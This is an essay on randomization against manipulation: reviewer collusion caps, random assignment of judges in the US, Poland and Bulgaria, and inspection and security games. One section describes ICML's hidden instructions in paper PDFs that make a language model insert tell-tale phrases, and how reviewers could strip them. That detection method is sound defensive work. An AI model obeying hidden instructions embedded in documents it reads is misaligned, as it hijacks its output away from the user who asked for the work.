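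Xing and Brian argue that the cap has a second, larger effect, which is to stop colluders from checking up on each other. Bids are private, so a colluder whose partner isn't assigned their paper can't tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. If colluders drop a partner after a set number of failures in a row, a limit of three to five works when bids succeed 67 per cent of the time. When bids succeed only 31 per cent of the time, keeping the risk of dropping an honest partner below 10 per cent takes a limit of seven. No limit works in that case, because a partner gains by not bidding when the limit is more than five.

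This result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If colluders accepted a 16 per cent risk, a limit of five would work again. Partners might also send each other screenshots of their bids, although a partner could change a bid after taking the screenshot. Xing and Brian recommend that conferences publish the cap, because the cap can create this distrust only if colluders know about it.

The cap's direct effect is easier to rely on. In Xing and Brian's simulation, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack by more than half, while honest reviewers kept 96.8 per cent of their match quality. According to Zhou and colleagues, AAAI responded to the reports of pacts by restricting two-way swaps, in which two authors review each other's papers. Xing and Brian also simulated a ban on these swaps. It barely affected the strongest attack, which used rings of three or more people. It also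 did little against pairs, because often only one of the two was assigned the other's paper.

The simulation also suggests that a conference could miss the damage entirely. When 5 per cent of reviewers colluded in the strongest way, 70 honest papers lost their places among the 1,500 accepted, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed because the displaced papers and their replacements were all near the borderline.

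### Hidden phrases at ICML

The model implies that conferences need a better chance of catching dishonest reviewers and a serious punishment for those they catch. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried this in 2026, though against forbidden AI use rather than collusion. It put each reviewer under one of two policies. Policy A banned all use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

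ICML's rules also allowed the organizers to assign some reviewers to a policy at random. This would let them compare the scores given under each policy, correct for systematic differences and learn which policy works better. They put reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or said either policy was fine, so only reviewers who accepted either could be assigned at random.

To catch violations, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that a language model could read but a person would not normally see. The instructions told the model to include two phrases in its review. The organizers drew these phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer was therefore very unlikely to use both by accident. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives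 a probability of 0.0001 that the test wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. A person also checked every flagged review.

The test found 795 violations, about 1 per cent of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. For each paper, ICML requires authors to nominate a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other submissions in return. The organizers rejected 497 papers because their reciprocal reviewers, 398 people in all, had broken the ban. The organizers first reported that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, but corrected their post on 26 March to say that 108 of them had not been reciprocal reviewers for active submissions.

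The true number of violations was probably higher. The hidden instructions worked more than 80 per cent of the time with most models, but they became public early in the review period, and a reviewer who knew about them could remove them. The instructions would also not detect a colluder whose partner drafts the review, because the partner can give an AI model the original file, which lacks the hidden text.

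The punishment may matter more for collusion than the phrases do, because a reviewer who risks losing their own paper has much more at stake than one who risks a warning. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* announced that if a paper is involved in collusion, every paper by any of its authors could be rejected. That gives co-authors a reason to watch each other, but it can also punish people who knew nothing about the collusion.

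### What random matching can't stop

Random assignment can't keep reviewers honest once they have their papers. Two people who get each other's papers by chance can still agree to trade favourable reviews, a problem that Jecmen and colleagues leave open. An author who learns the reviewers' identities can also bribe or threaten them. Venice locked up its electors to prevent this, but conferences rely on anonymity, which a reviewer can give up with one message.

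AAAI's list of violations for its 2027 conference includes creating fake reviewers and coercing reviewers or organizers. The cap doesn't help against either. It applies to each account, so a person with three accounts gets three chances to review the same paper. Conferences therefore need identity checks, as visa lotteries do.

A cap is also less useful in small fields. If each paper needs three reviewers and the cap is one half, at least six people must have a chance of being assigned to it. If a narrow topic has only four qualified reviewers, the organizers have to add people who know less about it or raise the cap. Neither helps much if all four experts are in the same ring.

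Colluders can also trade across conferences. A researcher who reviews a friend's paper in spring can collect the favour at another conference in autumn, and neither conference's records will show a swap. Each conference's cap still makes its half of the trade less likely to succeed, but the conferences would have to share records of who reviewed whom to detect the whole trade.

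## Does random assignment of judges prevent case steering?

Litigants often have more at stake than authors, and judges in the same courthouse can decide similar cases very differently. Random assignment is supposed to prevent both judge shopping (trying to get a particular judge) and case steering (sending a case to a particular judge from inside the court).

### How litigants choose a judge

A litigant can exploit any predictable assignment rule. In the Norwegian court that assigned each judge certain case-number digits, a lawyer who knew the latest case number could have waited to file until a preferred judge's digit came up.

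Some American federal courts made it much easier to steer a case to a particular judge. Many of the country's 94 federal districts are split into divisions, and in some divisions a single judge hears all or nearly all civil cases, so anyone who files there knows who the judge will be. In Amarillo, Texas, that judge was Matthew Kacsmaryk, a conservative appointed by President Trump. A group of anti-abortion doctors incorporated in Amarillo in August 2022 and sued there three months later to overturn the federal approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. Kacsmaryk suspended the approval in April 2023. Higher courts kept the pill available, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctors had no standing to sue.

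Judge shopping also happens in purely commercial cases. In November 2021, Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis complained to the Chief Justice that nearly a quarter of the country's pending patent suits were before one judge, Alan Albright of Waco, Texas. The next summer, the chief judge of Albright's district ordered that new patent suits filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges. Many patent owners then filed in the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas, which soon had more patent suits than Albright's district.

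Random assignment doesn't prevent steering when a litigant can enter the draw more than once. If one judge in four is sympathetic, a lawyer who files five similar suits has a 76 per cent chance of drawing at least one sympathetic judge, and can then drop the other four suits. In 2022, lawyers challenging Alabama's ban on gender-transition treatment for minors dropped two suits after both came before Judge Liles Burke, and some of them quickly filed a new one with different plaintiffs. That suit also ended up before Burke, and a panel of three federal judges later found that eleven of the lawyers had tried to manipulate the assignment. Courts can discourage this by sending a refiled suit back to the first judge, much as the H-1B lottery now counts each worker only once.

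### The 2024 guidance

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, announced that district courts should assign some civil suits at random among all their judges, regardless of the division where the suits were filed. The policy covers suits that seek an injunction or a declaratory judgment to block or compel a state or federal government action. It therefore covers the mifepristone suit but not an ordinary patent suit between two companies.

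After Republican senators objected, the Conference explained that the policy was only guidance. Federal law lets each district court decide how to divide its cases. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, had done the most to prompt the guidance. Within weeks, its chief judge told Senator Chuck Schumer that the district's judges had agreed to make no changes for now. Schumer and the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, introduced rival bills, but neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

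The Texas judges had a practical argument. The Northern District of Texas is large, and assigning cases at random across it can send a local dispute to a judge hundreds of miles away. The distance matters less in a suit against a federal agency, where the parties mostly argue about law and may never call a local witness.

Even when cases are assigned at random across a whole district, litigants can still choose the district. Random assignment therefore protects against choosing a judge only to the extent that the district's judges differ from each other. In 2025, many opponents of President Trump's orders sued in Massachusetts, where Democratic presidents had appointed nearly all the active judges. If nine in ten of a district's judges are sympathetic to the plaintiff, a random draw gives the plaintiff a 90 per cent chance of getting a sympathetic judge.

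### Is the assignment really random?

Federal appeals usually go to panels of three judges. Lawyers and researchers assumed for decades that the courts formed these panels at random, although in 1963 Judge Ben Cameron of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the South, accused its chief judge of putting supporters of desegregation on the panels that heard race cases.

Adam Chilton and Marin Levy tested the assumption that federal appeals courts assign judges to panels at random in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015). They collected several years of panel assignments from the twelve regional appeals courts and wrote a program that formed random panels from the same judges. They then compared how many Republican appointees sat on the real and simulated panels. In some of the courts, the real panels differed from the simulated ones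 by more than chance could plausibly explain.

Suppose a court has six Republican and six Democratic appointees. If it draws three judges at random, the chance that all three come from the same side is

$$\frac{2\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}} = \frac{40}{220} \approx 18\%$$

Out of 1,000 panels, about 182 should therefore be one-sided, give or take 12. A fair draw would produce 140 or fewer less than 0.1% of the time. Real courts are harder to test, because judges take leave, retire and can't sit on two panels at once. The simple formula ignores these constraints, but a simulation can include them.

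A departure from randomness doesn't prove that anyone steered a case. Levy interviewed judges and court staff for a follow-up, *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2017), and learned that courts also try to fit judges' schedules and have each judge sit with a variety of colleagues. These aims can make panels less random without favouring any litigant. But an official who adjusts the calendar for these reasons could also adjust it to steer a case, and the published calendar would look much the same.

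These tests also need many cases. If an official is paid to steer one important case a year and leaves the other 999 to chance, no average will change noticeably, and the court can still pass the test.

### Poland's secret draw

Since 2018, Poland's ordinary courts have assigned cases through a central computer system built by the Ministry of Justice and known by its Polish initials, SLPS. Court staff enter a case and its category, and the program uses a random number generator to draw a judge from those in the division who hear such cases. It then produces a report of the draw. Judges with administrative duties can have a smaller share of cases, and the minister sets the rules by regulation.

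Giving every judge an equal chance at each case can leave workloads uneven. If a program assigned 100 cases to ten judges this way, the busiest judge would typically get about 15 and the least busy 5 or 6. The program can even this out by making judges who already have many cases less likely to be chosen, but the next judge then becomes easier to predict. An official who can change a judge's share of cases, or record a judge as absent on the day a case is assigned, can also influence the result without altering the random number generator.

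The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, asked for the algorithm, and the ministry refused to release it. In April 2021, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. The ministry then published a written description but not the source code.

A description tells people what the program is supposed to do. It might state that every available judge has a chance in proportion to that judge's share of cases. The source code would let a programmer check whether this is true. For example, a bug could leave out the last judge on each list, or the program could start its generator from the time of day, so that anyone who knew the exact second of the draw could predict the result. The written description would be the same in either case. (Even the source code can't prove that the ministry runs the published version, which takes separate technical evidence.)

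EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary on a Polish case before the EU's Court of Justice, explains that courts normally presume officials have followed the rules until someone shows otherwise. A litigant who can't inspect the program that assigns judges has no way to rebut that presumption.

CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* calls the system "AI-driven", but as EU Law Radar points out, a random number generator isn't obviously an AI system. The danger depends on who controls the program and who can check it, and would be the same if the program were much simpler.

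### One judge drawn, two chosen

Judges nicknamed SLPS the "ziobrolotek", a pun on a Polish lottery and the name of Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister when the system began. A later minister, Waldemar Żurek, issued an order on 29 September 2025 that reduced the role of SLPS. Until then, it had drawn every member of a three-judge panel. Under the order, it draws only the reporting judge, who prepares the case. The other two are chosen under rules that the court's president sets after consulting the college, an administrative body within the court.

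Żurek's reason was delay. He complained that drawing whole panels put the same judge on several at once, so judges had to run between hearings and courts struggled to find a time when all three were free (300polityka, 2025). Fixed groups of judges are easier to schedule.

The National Council of the Judiciary and Poland's president challenged the order before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Council objected that the minister hadn't consulted it as the law requires. On 12 November 2025, the tribunal ruled unanimously that parts of the order were unlawful and departed from the draw required by statute (Constitutional Tribunal, *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation*, 2025). A minister can't override an act of parliament by regulation.

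However, the tribunal's own standing was in dispute. The government had already stopped publishing the tribunal's judgments, and the EU Court of Justice later held that the tribunal was no longer independent or impartial (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026, *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*). Poland therefore had no court whose ruling on the order's legality both sides would accept.

Whether or not the order is legal, it gives court presidents more room to steer cases, because the two judges they choose form a majority on a panel of three. Poland's justice minister appoints the court presidents. How far they can steer a case depends on when they have to choose the judges. Suppose a division has twelve judges, four of whom favour one party.

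| How the panel is formed | Chance that at least two of the three favour the party |
|---|---|
| The program draws all three | 24% |
| The president groups the judges into fixed trios in advance, and the program draws the reporting judge | Up to 50% |
| The president picks two judges after the program has drawn the reporting judge | Up to 100% |

In the second row, a president who knows the judges' views can put two of the four sympathetic judges in one trio and two in another, so that half the trios have a sympathetic majority. Rules set in advance, which Żurek promised, stop a president from choosing a panel for a particular case but do less to prevent favouring one type of litigant in every case. A court could draw the trios by lot once a year and keep most of the scheduling benefit.

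### Drawing again until the right judge comes up

An official who can take a case away from a judge can steer it without tampering with the draw. Suppose a court has ten judges, and an official wants the case to go to one of a particular four. The first draw has a 40 per cent chance of picking one of them. If it doesn't, the official can remove the judge on some pretext and order a new draw among the other nine. This raises the overall chance to 67 per cent, and the option of a second removal raises it to 83 per cent.

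Each of these draws is fair, so an expert could inspect the source code, confirm each draw report and test thousands of results without finding anything wrong. EU Law Radar compares the second draw to laundering, because the case seems to have reached its new judge by luck when someone had interfered one step earlier by removing the first judge. Only a record of who removed that judge, and why, would reveal the interference.

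A Polish example shows how little record a reassignment of cases may leave. In October 2021, the college of the regional court in Słupsk took about 70 pending cases from one judge. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Independence of judges* (2025), the college acted without her consent, gave no reasons and refused to let her see its decision. The college consisted of the regional court's president and the presidents of five lower courts. The judge believed they were punishing her for questioning whether some other judges had been lawfully appointed.

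In March 2025, the EU court ruled that a college may take cases from a judge only under objective and precise criteria, and must give its reasons, so that disguised punishment can be ruled out. If the Polish courts confirmed that the removal had broken EU law, the judge could keep hearing her cases. EU lawyers call judges' protection from pressure within the judiciary internal independence. Medina (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Medina delivered on 20 June 2024*, considered the same principle in an earlier dispute about Poland's random assignment rules.

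### The EU court's ruling on SLPS

Case C-159/25, given the invented name Rowicz, combined both problems. It began with two appeals about late payments between businesses in Warsaw. The college of the regional court released the judge assigned to them, and SLPS drew a replacement. The Warsaw court then asked the EU court whether a judge chosen this way could be an independent tribunal established by law. It argued that the release had broken Polish rules, that a minister controlled the program and that nobody outside could check the code. According to CADE, it also complained that the new draw had given one judge far too many of the released judge's cases.

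In an earlier Polish case, the EU court had held that a judge's order could be void if a serious breach in the judge's appointment raised reasonable doubts about independence. EU Law Radar expected that a similar ruling on how judges are assigned to cases would have opened court software in many other countries to scrutiny.

On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the court, proposed a narrower answer:

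- A country may not let a college take cases from a judge without legal criteria and stated reasons, even if the judge agrees.
- A country may assign cases by a random number generator if it has safeguards against arbitrary use and interference.
- The judge needs no separate right to appeal against the reassignment, as long as a court can review it within the case itself.

The court ruled on 15 October. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the new judge counted as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even though the first judge could not challenge the reassignment. The Warsaw court had called the first judge's release arbitrary, but the court said she had been released at her own request. It also said that SLPS should work under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorized interference.

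The difference from Słupsk makes sense if the main fear is punishment, because a judge who asks to give up a case is not being punished for keeping it. But consent protects the parties less well than it protects the judge. A judge might ask to be released under pressure or as a favour to someone who wants another draw. Spielmann's proposal dealt with this by requiring reasons in either situation. The call for transparent rules also doesn't settle the argument about source code, since the ministry can say its published description already sets out the rules.

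### Tampering with the software

Each Bulgarian court once ran its own copy of the assignment program, LawChoice. After a scandal over suspicious assignments at the Sofia City Court, the country switched to a central system in 2015. A local program is vulnerable because the people who run it work beside the judges and may know the litigants. They might repeat a draw until they like the result and keep only the last report. A central system takes this power away from local staff, but whoever runs it could then steer cases in every court in the country, which is the complaint about SLPS.

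Ukraine has made it a specific crime to unlawfully interfere with its courts' automated case system. A criminal penalty is useful only if interference leaves evidence, so the system has to record every attempted draw and every change to the list of judges. Someone other than the court's staff should hold a copy of these records.

### How much depends on the judge

Random assignment ensures that nobody can choose the judge, but it doesn't make judges agree with each other. A person's fate may therefore depend on luck instead of influence. In American asylum cases, the outcome can depend heavily on which judge is assigned.

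Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared immigration judges in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). At the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 per cent. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in about 54 per cent of cases and male judges in about 37 per cent.

In a 2016 report, the US Government Accountability Office tried to separate the judge's effect from other differences between cases by estimating a typical applicant's chances of being granted asylum before different judges. The chances varied from judge to judge by 47 percentage points for people who had applied before the government tried to deport them, and by 57 points for people who applied as a defence against deportation.

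Researchers can measure differences between judges only because applicants don't choose their judges. If a court sent its weakest cases to one judge, that judge would reject more people than the others even if all the judges applied the same standard. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of strong and weak cases, apart from chance. If every judge granted 40 per cent of claims on average and heard 100 cases, about 19 in 20 judges would have a grant rate between 30 and 50 per cent. A gap as wide as 5 to 88 per cent therefore has to come from the judges.

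Immigration courts don't assign every case at random. Some judges mostly hear cases of people in detention, who are less likely to have lawyers. This is why *Refugee Roulette* compared applicants of the same nationality in the same court, and the Government Accountability Office adjusted for differences between applicants. These comparisons would be more reliable if courts recorded which cases were assigned by a draw and which judges were in it.

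The same differences let researchers study the effects of judges' decisions. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who came before strict or lenient bail judges more or less by chance. They found that being held before trial made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Simply comparing detained and released defendants couldn't show this, because judges tend to detain people with stronger evidence against them.

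Litigants can use these statistics too. The better a lawyer can predict how each judge will rule, the more a client gains from getting a favourable one. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. This makes judge shopping harder, but it also stops outsiders from learning how much rulings depend on the judge or whether someone is steering cases. Random assignment is the better remedy because it makes the predictions much less useful to litigants while leaving researchers free to publish them.

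A random draw can't protect litigants from whoever chooses the judges. American immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which dismissed dozens of them in 2025. If a government replaces the judges who grant asylum most often, every applicant's chances fall, even though the draw is still fair.

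## How should an inspector choose whom to check?

A court has to give every case to some judge, but an inspector usually leaves most firms, tax returns or passengers unchecked. Anyone who knows in advance which ones will go unchecked can break the rules there. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) dates the first serious mathematical work on this problem to the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify disarmament.

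### The inspection game

Suppose a firm gains *g* by breaking a rule if nobody finds out and loses *F* if an inspector catches it. A firm that complies gets nothing either way. If the chance of an inspection is *p*, and inspections always uncover violations, a firm that breaks the rule can expect to gain

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,F$$

This is zero or less when

$$p \ge \frac{g}{g+F}$$

If *g* is 10 and *F* is 40, the threshold is 20 per cent, so an agency that oversees 1,000 such firms can deter all of them with 200 random inspections a year. At exactly 20 per cent a firm is indifferent, and a 201st inspection would give it a reason to comply. If the firms know in advance which 200 the agency will visit, only those 200 comply. The table compares these two policies with two that use only 100 inspections.

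| Inspections | Firms that violate | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| 200, drawn from all 1,000 firms | 0 | 0 |
| 200, on a known list | 800 | 0 |
| 100, drawn from all 1,000 firms | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100, drawn from an announced group of 500 | 500 | 0 |

An agency that can carry out only 100 inspections does better to concentrate them on half the firms, because a 10 per cent chance of inspection deters nobody. But if its superiors judge it by the number of violations it finds, spreading the inspections over all the firms will look like the best of the four policies.

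The threshold applies to the probability of detecting a violation, as in Avenhaus's version of the game for arms control treaties. If inspectors miss half the violations they look for, the agency needs 400 inspections to deter the same firms.

### Why it helps to commit

If every firm complies, the agency has no reason to keep paying for inspections. Firms can predict that it will cut back, so some start to violate, and inspections become worthwhile again. Suppose an inspection costs the agency 1 and catching a violator is worth 5 to it. The agency is then willing to inspect only if at least one firm in five is violating. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the agency inspects 200 firms and about 200 firms violate. It catches 40 of the violators and misses the other 160.

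If the agency publicly commits to inspecting 200 randomly drawn firms every year, whatever it expects to find, it carries out as many inspections as before, but no firm gains by violating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side acts. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) proves that in any game of this form the inspector should commit to the same probability it would have used without committing. The inspected party is then no worse off, and the inspector is better off, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to violation at that rate of inspection.

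The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by the mathematician Michael Maschler. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify. This check is needed because an agency that has scared everyone into complying is tempted to skip the inspections, just as Braverman and Garg's colleges were tempted to drop their lottery once applicants had been honest.

An inspector that cares only about money may gain nothing from committing to a checking rate. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The threshold rate for deterring fare dodgers is the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors should check one passenger in 20. At that rate, the transport association collects as much from a dodger, on average, as from a passenger who buys a ticket, so it has a financial reason to commit only if dodging harms it in some other way.

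Commitment becomes more important when a test can give false alarms. Checking honest people then hurts both sides, and Avenhaus shows that an inspector who decides each time whether to check can't count on full compliance. If the inspector instead credibly announces a testing rule, including how often it will raise false alarms, the inspected party complies. Honest people still sometimes come under suspicion.

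A strict commitment can also waste effort. According to *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a uniform enforcement policy deters polluters but leads to too much enforcement, whereas an agency that keeps its discretion can investigate a large spill more thoroughly than a small one. An agency could get most of the benefit of each approach by committing to a minimum number of random inspections and spending the rest of its budget at its discretion.

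It also matters whether firms can tell when the inspections have run out. Suppose an agency visits each firm once a year, in a month of its choosing. After the visit, the firm is safe from inspection until January. If the penalty is four times the gain from a violation, von Stengel's formula gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 16 chance of the visit and December a 5 in 16 chance. The agency tends to delay the visit because it can't deter the firm afterwards. Even if the agency commits to its strategy in advance, the firm complies only until the visit and then violates. Drawing firms afresh each month avoids this, because a firm inspected in January is as likely as any other to be inspected in February.

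### How many checks will find a problem?

Deterrence doesn't stop honest mistakes, or violations by people who misjudge the odds. An inspector also has to find these, whether they are in invoices, food shipments or records of what an AI system did. If a share *s* of the items is bad, one random check misses the bad items with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that *m* checks find at least one bad item is therefore

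$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If 5 per cent of the items are bad, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are bad, it takes 299. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the share of bad items.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the pile. Fifty-nine are enough for a million invoices, and for 1,000 the number falls only to 57, because the inspector doesn't check the same invoice twice. The quality of the checks has a much larger effect. An inspector who recognizes a bad invoice only half the time needs 119 checks instead of 59.

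A clean sample doesn't prove that everything is in order. If 5 per cent or more of the items were bad, 59 random checks would all come back clean less than one time in 20. Random checks are also nearly useless for finding a single dangerous item. If only one of 10,000 items is dangerous, an inspector has to check 9,500 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

The main argument for using predictions is that they can reduce the number of checks needed. If a model can pick out a group in which 5 per cent of items are bad instead of 1 per cent, the inspector needs 59 checks instead of 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad item.

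### Profiles that people can test

From 1999, American airports used a program called CAPS to select passengers for extra screening. It compared their ticket records with a secret profile and also flagged a few people at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that keeping the profile secret didn't protect it, because passengers notice when someone searches their bags. Before doing anything illegal, a group can therefore find out which of its members the profile misses. The group needs only one such person, even if the profile flags nearly everyone else in it.

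Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that staff could search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. They also assumed that a thorough search catches an attacker 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent. The table gives the results of their formula. The middle row uses an invented figure for how well the profile works on attackers who haven't tested it.

| How staff choose the 8% | Attacker's chance of a thorough search | Chance of catching the attacker |
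|---|---|---|
| All at random | 8% | 29% |
| 6% by profile and 2% at random, if the profile flags half of attackers | 52% | 51% |
| 6% by profile and 2% at random, after full testing | 2% | 26% |

In the simulations, profiling became worse than random selection once an attacker had passed unflagged four times, even when the profile distinguished attackers from other passengers quite well.

The difference between 29 and 26 per cent is small because ordinary screening catches most of the attackers in this example. If only thorough searches could catch anyone, the figures would be 6 and 1.5 per cent. The argument also assumes that a person's risk score stays about the same from one trip to the next and that attackers can test the system without risk. An inspector could make both assumptions less true by changing the profile often and looking for people who seem to be testing it.

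The same problem affects any fixed model for choosing audits. Someone who files tax returns under several names can vary the deductions and learn which ones don't trigger an audit. Similarly, Geary and Gouk's applicants reduced the advantage of a hidden model by pooling their results.

Random checks can limit the damage if they keep every firm's chance of inspection above the deterrence threshold. Suppose the agency with 1,000 firms inspects the 100 with the highest risk scores and draws 180 of the other 900 at random. A firm that discovers it has a low score still faces a 20 per cent chance of inspection, which is enough to deter it. This takes 280 inspections, compared with 200 if the agency checked 20 per cent of all firms at random. The extra 80 are worthwhile only if some high-scoring firms would break the rules by accident or despite a 20 per cent chance of inspection.

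A model can do more for deterrence by predicting how much each firm would gain from cheating. If 100 of the firms would gain 40 instead of 10, deterring them requires a 50 per cent chance of inspection. The agency can deter everyone with 50 random inspections in that group and 180 among the rest, or 230 in total. If it couldn't tell the groups apart, it would need 500. Avenhaus mentions the same result from research on arms control, where inspectors should put the most effort into sites where there is most to gain from cheating.

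### The square root of suspicion

Suppose that inspectors are looking for one culprit in a large population, and a model gives the probability that each person is the culprit. The inspectors keep no record of whom they have already cleared, as at an airport checkpoint, so they may check the same innocent person many times. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, the computational scientist William Press worked out how often they should check each person.

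If $p_j$ is the probability that person *j* is the culprit and $q_j$ is the share of checks that fall on that person, it takes $1/q_j$ checks on average to reach person *j*. The average number of checks needed to find the culprit is therefore

$$\sum_j \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Since the shares have to add up to 1, this number is lowest when moving a small share of checks from one person to another no longer helps. That happens when $p_j/q_j^2$ is the same for everyone, so

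$$q_j \propto \sqrt{p_j}$$

Inspectors should check someone who is 100 times as likely as another person to be the culprit only 10 times as often. If ten people in a group of 1,000 are each 100 times as likely to be the culprit as any of the other 990, there is about an even chance that the culprit is one of the ten.

| Rule | Share of checks on the ten | Average checks if the culprit is one of the ten | Average checks if not | Overall average |
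|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 20 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of suspicion | 9% | 109 | 1,090 | 597 |

Checking people in proportion to suspicion is no better than ignoring suspicion. Inspectors who do this find the culprit quickly half the time, but otherwise they use half their effort on ten innocent people. Press also considers checks that sometimes fail to recognize the culprit. Inspectors should then check people more often if their guilt is harder to spot.

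An inspector who can keep records should do so. Checking these 1,000 people once each, starting with the most suspect, would take about 254 checks on average. The square-root rule is for when records are impractical or a society doesn't want the state to work through a list of its citizens. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, and Press warned, according to Discover magazine, that terrorist profiles are notoriously hard to construct.

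In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Xiao-Li Meng (2012) objects that Press solves the wrong problem for airports. Press minimizes the time until inspectors find the culprit, but airport staff have only one chance to stop someone who is about to attack a plane. The best policy is then to check the most suspect people until staff run out of capacity. In Meng's example, staff can check 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes 15 per cent of the time if they check the most suspect, 34 per cent if they use the square-root rule and 75 per cent if they choose passengers at random.

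The best policy changes again when inspectors make many rounds of checks. If they pick a person with probability *q* in each of *L* rounds, that person escapes every time with probability $(1-q)^L$, which has the same form as the sampling formula. Meng shows that, as *L* grows, the policy with the lowest chance of escape approaches checking everyone equally. The square-root rule eventually does worse than equal checks because, under it, inspectors too rarely check the people who seem least suspect.

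Meng's calculation is right if the suspicion scores stay accurate. But an inspector who checks only the 220 most suspect people never checks the other 660, and *Carnival Booth* describes how a group could identify a member who is among them. Against such a group, Meng's best policy would fail every time, while checking everyone with equal probability would still stop the attacker a quarter of the time. The best rule therefore depends on whether the people being checked can respond to it.

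### Security games

Security games include that response in the calculation. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks the target with the highest expected gain.

Suppose one dog team has to guard two airport terminals. An attack would do 8 units of damage at the large terminal and 2 at the small one, but it would fail if the team was there. If the team always stays at the large terminal, the attacker chooses the small one and does 2 units of damage. If the team tosses a coin each day, the attacker chooses the large terminal and does 4 units on average. The best plan is to choose at random each day, with an 80 per cent chance of guarding the large terminal. The attacker then does 1.6 units on average at either terminal, so learning the odds doesn't help.

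Los Angeles International Airport has used this method since August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe the program, called ARMOR, which first chose where police set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November 2007 it also began to schedule dog patrols in the terminals. The program allows for several types of adversary, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, who value targets differently. It chooses the police's probabilities *x* to solve

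$$\max_x \sum_l p_l\, R_l\big(x, a_l(x)\big)$$

where $p_l$ is the chance of facing type *l*, $a_l(x)$ is that type's best response to the probabilities, and $R_l$ is the resulting payoff to the police. A random draw with these probabilities then produces the actual schedule.

The schedule makes the best use of the available officers and dogs only if someone supplies accurate payoffs. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that a related system for assigning air marshals to flights could require thousands or even hundreds of thousands of separate numbers. The researchers had to automate much of the process of collecting these from security experts.

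It is also hard to tell whether such systems work. The Los Angeles police reported more arrests for offences such as carrying drugs or concealed firearms after ARMOR began. But arrests also depend on how many people commit these offences, which successful deterrence would reduce. Pita and colleagues explain that controlled experiments are often impossible, partly because deliberately giving some places worse protection would be unethical.

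ARMOR lets officers change the schedule when they have new information, though they rarely do. Without this option, the police might not have accepted the program. But each change moves the schedule away from the calculated odds, and if an officer often made similar changes, outsiders could learn the pattern.

### Where the assumptions fail

An agency rarely knows how much firms gain by breaking the rules. If the gain in the first example is 20 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The agency then needs 334 inspections, and the 200 it carries out deter nobody. Random inspections at least reveal this mistake, because they turn up many violations where the agency expected none. Inspecting a fixed list would not reveal it, because the firms on the list comply.

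The penalty may also be too small. *F* is what a caught firm loses compared with having complied, so if the firm only has to give back what it gained, *F* is zero and only the certainty of inspection deters it. A large fine is no better if the firm would go bankrupt before paying it. In theory, an agency could save money by imposing enormous penalties and inspecting very few firms; with an *F* of 990, ten inspections would deter all 1,000. But courts may refuse to impose such a penalty for a small violation, and any false alarm would ruin an innocent firm.

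Inspection schedules leak, and people can recognize inspectors. Avenhaus reports that Munich's ratio of fares to fines roughly matched its rate of ticket checks, so the fines should have covered the cost of the checks. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus says this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone.

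A draw can also leak if it is made too early. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a warning that passengers could learn from the bar code on their boarding pass whether they would get a full or a limited check. It suggests rolling dice at the checkpoint instead. Even a partial leak can undo deterrence. If half of the 200 firms hear about their inspection in time to hide the evidence, the probability of detection falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and every firm gains by violating.

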